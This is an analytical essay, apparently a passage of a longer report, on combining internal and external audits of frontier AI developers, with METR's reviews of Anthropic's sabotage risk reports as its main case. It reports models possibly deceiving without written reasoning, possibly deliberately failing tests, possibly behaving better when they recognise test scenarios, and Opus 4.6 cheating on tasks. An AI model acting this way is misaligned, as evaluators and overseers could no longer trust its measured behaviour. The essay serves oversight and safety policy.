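However, the bill doesn't clearly require the largest developers to finish the repairs that their assessors recommend. They must describe what they have done or intend to do, and they may not misrepresent it. If a company also violates its own framework by not making a repair, the daily penalty could apply. Otherwise, a company might honestly describe an inadequate plan, receive an unfavourable opinion from its assessor, and face no penalty unless the risk was serious enough for an emergency order.

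Auditors also worry about liability. Brundage and colleagues recommend limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices, as long as victims can still hold someone responsible. The FRONTIER Act goes much further and would make licensed assessors immune from claims over a catastrophe unless someone proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A careless assessor could lose its licence but would owe the victims nothing. Some protection is reasonable, since one lawsuit over a disaster could bankrupt any of today's evaluators, but immunity for gross carelessness seems too generous. A cap on damages, backed by compulsory insurance, would still give assessors some financial reason to be careful.

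### Should a voluntary audit count as compliance?

If a good audit counted in their favour with regulators, companies would have more reason to volunteer and would avoid paying for the same work twice. The objection is that a company choosing its own auditor, scope and dates could buy legal protection cheaply, as the case of X suggests.

A regulator should accept a voluntary audit as evidence of compliance but never as conclusive proof. The audit's weight should depend on how closely it matches the legal requirements. An audit that covers the right period, tests the duty in question and comes with complete working papers might save the regulator from repeating the work.

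The regulator should also require the company to declare every audit of the subject that it commissioned, including any that it stopped early. Suppose a company is breaking a rule, and each auditor has a 30% chance of missing the violation. If the company hires three auditors who work independently, the chance that at least one misses it is

$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 0.66.$$

A company that could submit only the best of the three reports would have a clean one about two times in three.

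A voluntary audit could already help a company under Illinois law. The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A company that had relied on a thorough audit could use it to show that its statement was reasonable. If the auditor had warned that the statement was wrong, the audit record would make that defence very hard to sustain.

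## Combining internal and external checks

Much of the evidence in a regulator file comes from the company's own staff, who run far more tests than outsiders and know where the records are. They also share assumptions, managers and a launch date, so they can all overlook the same fault. An outside auditor may notice it, but one who relies entirely on the staff's reports can easily overlook it too.

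### The three lines

Banks and many other large companies divide responsibility for risk among three groups of staff, which auditors call the three lines. The first line does the work and is responsible for managing the risks that come with it. At an AI developer, it includes the researchers who train a model and the team that turns it into a product. The second line sets the rules and monitors whether the first line follows them. It might include the people who write the safety policy or run the agent-monitoring system.

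The third line is internal audit, a unit that checks the other two and reports to the board of directors, not to the managers it checks. External auditors are outside all three lines because they don't work for the company.

Suppose a company promises to review every serious alert about its agents within 24 hours. The engineers who run the agents are in the first line, and the monitoring team, which counts the late reviews, is in the second. An internal auditor would check that count and whether some alerts never reached the team's queue. An external auditor might repeat part of this work and also ask whether the internal auditor was free to report its findings.

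Reporting to the board matters because the head of monitoring may work for an executive who has promised a launch date, and a bad count could go no further than that executive. But reporting directly to the board adds little if the directors rarely ask questions or the chief executive dominates them. The White House Accord's internal team and board committee resemble parts of this structure, though the accord doesn't specify whom the internal team reports to day to day.

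### What an internal audit unit could do

Internal audit dates to the 1930s and is now standard in listed companies, finance and the public sector. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels at which an internal audit unit could work.

| Level | A question the unit might ask | How fast the answer goes out of date | Cost and disruption |
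| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Do the filters still block dangerous requests when someone attacks them? | Fast | High |
| System | Does monitoring cover every internal agent? | Moderately fast | Medium |
| Governance | Can a manager override a failed safety test without telling the board? | Slowly | Low |

Developers already pay outsiders to examine models, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that these checks covered company-wide controls, governance or compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks. An internal unit could therefore add the most at the system and governance levels, where ordinary audit skills are also more useful.

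Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed a system-level fault of this kind. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people could use those platforms. Testers could have attacked the filters for months without discovering the gap, because the filters may have worked well wherever they were switched on. An auditor could have found it by listing every route to the models and checking which ones had filters.

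#### Staff, timing and access

A company can staff its internal audit function with its own employees, hire an outside firm for it, or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a combination, with a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. The executive can read the most sensitive material and give each specialist only what the task requires. The executive also proposes an audit plan based on where the risks are greatest, and the board approves it.

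A yearly plan alone may be too slow. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover roughly three releases. They recommend auditing different subjects at different frequencies. An auditor might examine the board's oversight once a year, review model tests before each release, and check continuously that the monitoring system is still on.

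An internal auditor can in principle see everything, including organisation charts, incident records, staff interviews and code, without negotiating a new contract each time. It is also there all year. If managers cut the weekend monitoring shift in March, the internal auditor can ask about it then, while an external auditor who arrives in June may see only that the alerts are late. Embedded evaluators have some of these advantages, but the company can end their access.

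Internal auditors still work for the company, and outsiders rarely see their reports. If much of their pay comes in shares, a finding that delays a launch could cost them a lot of money. A developer could reduce this problem by paying internal auditors in cash and letting only the board dismiss them. Schuett, an AI governance researcher whom Gomez and colleagues cite, warned that real independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies.

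Developers that signed the European Union's code of practice already need something close to this function. They must make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management is adequate, and that person's findings must go to the board or an equivalent body. The code does not specify whether the person is an employee.

### What outsiders can add

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three functions for outside assessors: confirming a company's own assessment, testing its claims with different methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the company lacks.

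Outsiders can confirm a company's safety assessment in several ways. In a replication, they rerun the company's tests. In a methodology review, they ask whether the tests measure the right thing, for example whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. In a holistic review, they examine the whole argument from the test results to the conclusion that a model is safe enough.

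| What outsiders do | Faults they are likely to catch | Faults they are likely to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replicate tests | Bugs, scoring errors, results that depend on one wording | A test that measures the wrong thing |
| Review methods | Badly designed tests, missing scenarios | Mistakes made while running the tests |
| Review the whole argument | Weak reasoning, unstated assumptions | Facts that nobody wrote down |
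| Test with their own methods | Abilities and weaknesses that the company's tests can't detect | Failures of control inside the company |
| Supply expertise | Dangers that only a specialist would recognise | Poor use of the specialist's advice |

In November 2025, OpenAI described three forms of outside work on its models, which match the Forum's functions fairly well. Outside laboratories used their own methods to test GPT-5 on hacking, deception, long autonomous tasks and planning laboratory work. For the open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI instead asked outsiders to review its methods, because few of them had the equipment to repeat its large retraining experiments. OpenAI changed the experiments in response, published which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it rejected the others.

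In the third form, specialists supplied expertise. OpenAI asked biology specialists who had tried its helpful-only model to score how much it would help an expert like them compared with a novice. This can reveal that a model has solved a step on which beginners usually fail. But the specialists have to imagine being beginners, and they may have forgotten what once confused them.

The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model that is far from a danger threshold, and that developers might add tests with other methods as models get closer. This saves money, but it relies on the company's own tests to show how close the model is. If those tests badly underestimate how close it is, the company will rely on confirmation alone when tests with other methods are most needed. Outsiders could guard against this by occasionally running their own tests on a model that seems safe.

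### Anthropic's reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic and METR have produced the fullest public record of internal and external reviewers checking the same arguments. METR reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments, mostly through what the Forum calls holistic reviews, though it also used its own tests.

| | First sabotage report | Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's work began | 20 August 2025 | 11 February 2026 | 6 March 2026 |
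| METR published | 28 October 2025 | 12 March 2026 | 8 May 2026 |
| View of Anthropic's conclusion | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed, but relied on other evidence |
| Main dispute | Whether the model could hide its aims without writing about them | Whether the tests would reveal bad behaviour, and how capable the model was | Whether a staff survey could rule out the danger |
| Taken partly on trust | Estimates of computing power | Private explanations of test results and training | Summaries of conversations with staff |

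#### The first sabotage report

In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman (2025) recalls that the first report, which he co-wrote, took about six months and required information from hundreds of people. He and his co-authors identified nine ways in which a model's sabotage could lead to catastrophe and asked who would notice each one, whom that person would tell, and how quickly anyone would act. Simply having to write the argument down led them to discover a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking, although it mattered to two or three of the nine.

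Anthropic had two sets of reviewers, METR and the internal Alignment Stress-Testing team. The internal team had the same information as the authors, checked their facts and wrote a critique.

By asking about training pressure on the model's chain of thought, METR uncovered a problem that people inside Anthropic had missed. Anthropic (2025) acknowledged internal miscommunications about this part of training. The company had moved away from such pressure in newer models, and it credited METR with speeding up some of the changes.

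METR also tried to avoid relying on Anthropic's official answers to its list of assumptions, one of which was that nobody had seen the model deliberately fail tests. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen those answers, to check whether they would independently say the same. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact others privately. METR managed to hold only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. The method is good, but METR had too little time to use it properly, and for many claims it had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith.

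Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about hidden aims. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 would have to plan any serious deception in its written reasoning, where monitors would probably notice it. METR replied that training might make some deception "instinctual", so the model could deceive without writing anything down. METR still thought this unlikely to produce serious sabotage, because the model's abilities were limited.

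An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists three and nine. Anthropic's late edits improved its report mainly by describing the existing situation more clearly. The model and its safeguards stayed much the same, so the lower counts don't show a large improvement in safety.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that they did not endorse every concern in the two reviews, and that more discussion might have resolved some disagreements. They still published all three documents in October. That seems right, because readers learn more from seeing the disagreements early than from waiting months for a consensus.

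#### Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 also carried a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), but with two major objections. It thought the model might recognise Anthropic's artificial test scenarios and behave better in them, and it saw little convincing evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself.

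METR's own tests supported the first objection. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 attempts, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison was rough because METR used different equipment and checks for the two models. Still, the cheating suggested that Anthropic's assessment might have missed other bad behaviour. METR marked itself "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the assessment.

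METR accepted the overall conclusion partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but it is not available before a release. Given the same report on launch day, the reviewers would have been less confident, and that is when their opinion could have made the most difference.

Experience with the previous report also helped METR. The argument in the 2025 report depended on several conditions, including that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Anthropic left this condition out of the 2026 report, and METR asked for it to be restored. A reviewer who had read only the new report could easily have missed the omission.

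METR softened some of its objections after Anthropic gave it private explanations. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that staff had given those a basic check by hand. Partly because of this information, METR downgraded a significant issue to a minor one. METR was right to consider the explanation, but it relied on Anthropic's description of a check that METR hadn't carried out itself.

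METR shared a draft on 25 February, and Anthropic sent back a revised report six days later. METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review but kept both major objections. Six days was enough time for Anthropic to clarify its claims, but running convincing new tests of what the model could do or hide would have taken much longer.

#### Automated research

The third argument was about the risk that Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied heavily on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

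METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the most reassuring answer available to the 16 surveyed employees was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 could have chosen it even if they thought the chance was 40%, giving Anthropic a unanimous result compatible with a very worrying level of risk. METR recommended a larger sample and finer choices, which could include a chance below 1%.

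Five of the 16 employees did not choose "unlikely" at first. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. Four then gave the reassuring answer, and the fifth never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that anyone had pressed them hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But even without pressure, following up only the worrying answers is a poor method because it can only reduce their number. Anthropic could have questioned all 16 employees, or a random sample from each group.

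METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research enormously while people still chose its overall direction, so ruling out full automation was not enough. METR's November assessment inside Anthropic was largely about this kind of acceleration.

Without outside evidence to support its agreement with the company's conclusion, METR would probably have asked for much more information and might have classed some of the issues as critical. A reviewer who reads only the company's argument can find that it is weak, but can't tell whether its conclusion is false.

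### When both checks miss the same fault

Imagine that a company has 100 serious faults. Its internal checks miss 20 of them, and its external auditor misses 30. The number that both miss depends on how often the auditor overlooks the faults that the insiders have already missed:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{insiders miss}) \times P(\text{outsiders miss} \mid \text{insiders miss}).$$

If the two groups' errors are independent, the auditor misses 30% of those 20 faults, just as it misses 30% of the rest. Both groups then miss $0.20 \times 0.30 = 0.06$ of all faults, or six.

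Now suppose the auditor only reviews what the insiders wrote. It is good at finding mistakes in the text but is unlikely to notice a fault that the text doesn't mention. If it overlooks three quarters of the faults that insiders missed, both groups miss $0.20 \times 0.75 = 0.15$ of the total, or 15 faults.

| Of 100 serious faults | Independent errors | Outsiders review the insiders' text |
| --- | --- | --- |
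| Both groups find | 56 | 65 |
| Only insiders find | 24 | 15 |
| Only outsiders find | 14 | 5 |
| Both groups miss | 6 | 15 |

The auditor finds 70 faults in each case, so its record looks equally good. But in the second case the company already knew about most of these faults, and two and a half times as many remain undetected.

A weaker auditor with its own methods can therefore be more useful. If an independent tester misses half of all faults, both groups miss only $0.20 \times 0.50 = 0.10$, or ten faults. That is fewer than the 15 missed with the reviewer, even though the reviewer finds 70 faults and the tester finds 50. A company that ranked auditors by the number of faults they found would hire the less useful one.

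Agreement between the two groups can also be misleading. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. Auditors could estimate the number of faults in the same way:

$$\text{total faults} \approx \frac{\text{found by insiders} \times \text{found by outsiders}}{\text{found by both}}.$$

With independent errors, the formula gives $80 \times 70 / 56 = 100$. The two groups have found 94 between them, so they correctly estimate that six remain. In the second case it gives $80 \times 70 / 65 \approx 86$. They have found 85, so they would expect about one more, but 15 remain. The formula assumes independence, so it is least accurate when the outsiders have followed the insiders most closely.

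These figures are invented, and nobody has measured them for an AI developer. Real auditors will fall between the two cases. METR found the miscommunication about training by asking a question that went beyond Anthropic's text, and it found the cheating by running its own tests. In its spring pilot with four developers, METR went further and built its own argument about the risk.

### Method, order and handover

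Outsiders should spend a good part of their time on work that the insiders haven't done. They might test the model with their own tasks, draw their own sample of logs, or interview people whom the company didn't consult for its report. Reviewing the company's argument is still worthwhile because it costs less and catches bad reasoning. A review alone may be enough for a minor control, but not for a risk that could kill many people.

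External reviewers could spend the first few days writing down the risks they would expect and the evidence that would reassure them. They would then read the company's report, and only after that the internal team's critique of it. This order matters because people find it hard to think of new dangers after reading a well-organised list of them.

In 2025, Anthropic instead sent METR the draft report on 20 August and the Stress-Testing team's draft review shortly afterwards. Having the internal review probably saved METR from repeating work, but when the two reviews agreed, readers couldn't tell how independently METR had reached its view. Holding back the internal review for two weeks would have had little downside.

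Bowman recalls that the external review was tricky to set up, and that it took several attempts to work out what METR should ask for and where to put the files. A standard handover would help the next auditor. Besides test results and records, it could include:

- incidents and near misses, even those that staff considered harmless
- tests that staff planned and then dropped
- disagreements among staff, with the names of people willing to discuss them
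- the conditions on which the previous report depended, and whether each still holds

Had Anthropic supplied the last item in 2026, METR would not have had to notice the missing condition about other developers by itself.

External auditors should also hand their recommendations over to an internal unit, which can follow each one after they leave until someone acts on it. For example, METR recommended in March that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, from 10% of use to nearly all of it. An internal auditor could check the percentage every month and tell the board if it stopped rising. The external auditor could then start its next visit with that record and test whether the figure was right.

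Internal and external reviewers will still miss what neither has been asked to examine. When METR began its second and third reviews, in February and March 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters still did not cover its feedback platforms. METR's reviews covered sabotage and automated research, and explicitly excluded the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. An internal audit unit could keep a single list of all serious risks, record when insiders and outsiders last examined each one, and show the board where a date is missing.

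### When insiders and outsiders disagree

A company that has two sets of findings needs a rule for combining them. In the example with independent errors, a company that repairs every fault either group reports will repair 94 out of 100. If it repairs only the faults both groups report, it will repair 56, fewer than the 80 it would have repaired with no outside auditor. Managers who dismiss an auditor's warning because their own team didn't find the fault are applying the second rule, perhaps without realising it.

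Acting on every warning would hold up some safe releases, because auditors also raise false alarms. If internal and external auditors each wrongly object to one safe release in ten, independently of each other, at least one group will object to 19% of safe releases. It therefore makes sense to let either group send a serious objection to the board, but not to let either block a release indefinitely.

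#### Who decides

The auditor should decide what its report concludes, but not whether the company releases a model. If it approved releases, it would later have to judge the results of its own decisions. The managers responsible for the launch shouldn't settle a serious objection either, since they have the most to gain from dismissing it. That leaves the board to settle it, and the board may need its own technical adviser to understand the dispute.

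The company's response to an issue could depend on its rating on METR's scale. Staff could settle minor issues themselves. A significant issue might require a written answer and a date for new evidence. A critical issue, meaning the auditor rejects the company's main conclusion, would go to the board. If directors decided to release the model anyway, they would record their reasons and name the person responsible for the remaining risk. OpenAI's published responses to the recommendations on gpt-oss are a useful precedent for the written answers.

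No public record shows how well Anthropic and METR would handle a critical issue, because none of the three published reviews describes one. The two organizations disagreed about evidence and reasoning but agreed that the risk was low, which is the easiest kind of disagreement for a company to accept.

#### Who tells the board

An external auditor should send its findings to the board at the same time as managers, and meet the directors without managers present. Otherwise the directors may hear about a critical objection only in a softened summary. The accord's board committee is supposed to receive reports from both internal and external auditors, but a report can still pass through several managers before reaching it.

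Access to the board is especially important when an auditor can't publish its findings. Under sample contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025, outside testers needed written approval before publishing, and anything they discovered by using an unreleased model was confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Still, a tester who found a serious danger before launch could not have warned the public without the company's permission, and the published terms gave testers no right to address the board.

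Oversight bodies also have to use the powers they have. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the company's directors, could request an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). He thought the Trust should at least request one next time. It might be better to make the review automatic unless the trustees decide against it and explain why, so that they can have a report checked without singling it out as suspicious.

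#### Whether release waits

METR's three reviews took about ten, four and nine weeks, and all came out after the models were public. The first appeared five months after Opus 4's release. If developers release major models about every 110 days, a ten-week wait before each release would use up most of the interval, and few companies would volunteer for that.

The auditor could do a shorter check before release, focusing on the few claims that would make the release unacceptable if they were false. The company would wait for the auditor's answer on those claims, and the full review could follow within a fixed number of weeks. This would work best if the auditor had already examined the previous model and the company had shared its draft argument while training was still under way.

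How long a company should wait before releasing a model depends partly on whether it can reverse the release. It can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, so some uncertainty may be tolerable. But it can't recall an open model's weights once people have downloaded them, so it should resolve critical objections before release, even if a competitor releases something similar in the meantime.

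Requiring the short check only before public release would also leave out the company's own use of a model. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, and the Hugging Face attack later involved a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A developer could require the check before giving thousands of internal agents access to a new model. Outsiders would find it harder to verify when those agents started than when a model launched, but an internal auditor with access to the computing records could confirm it.
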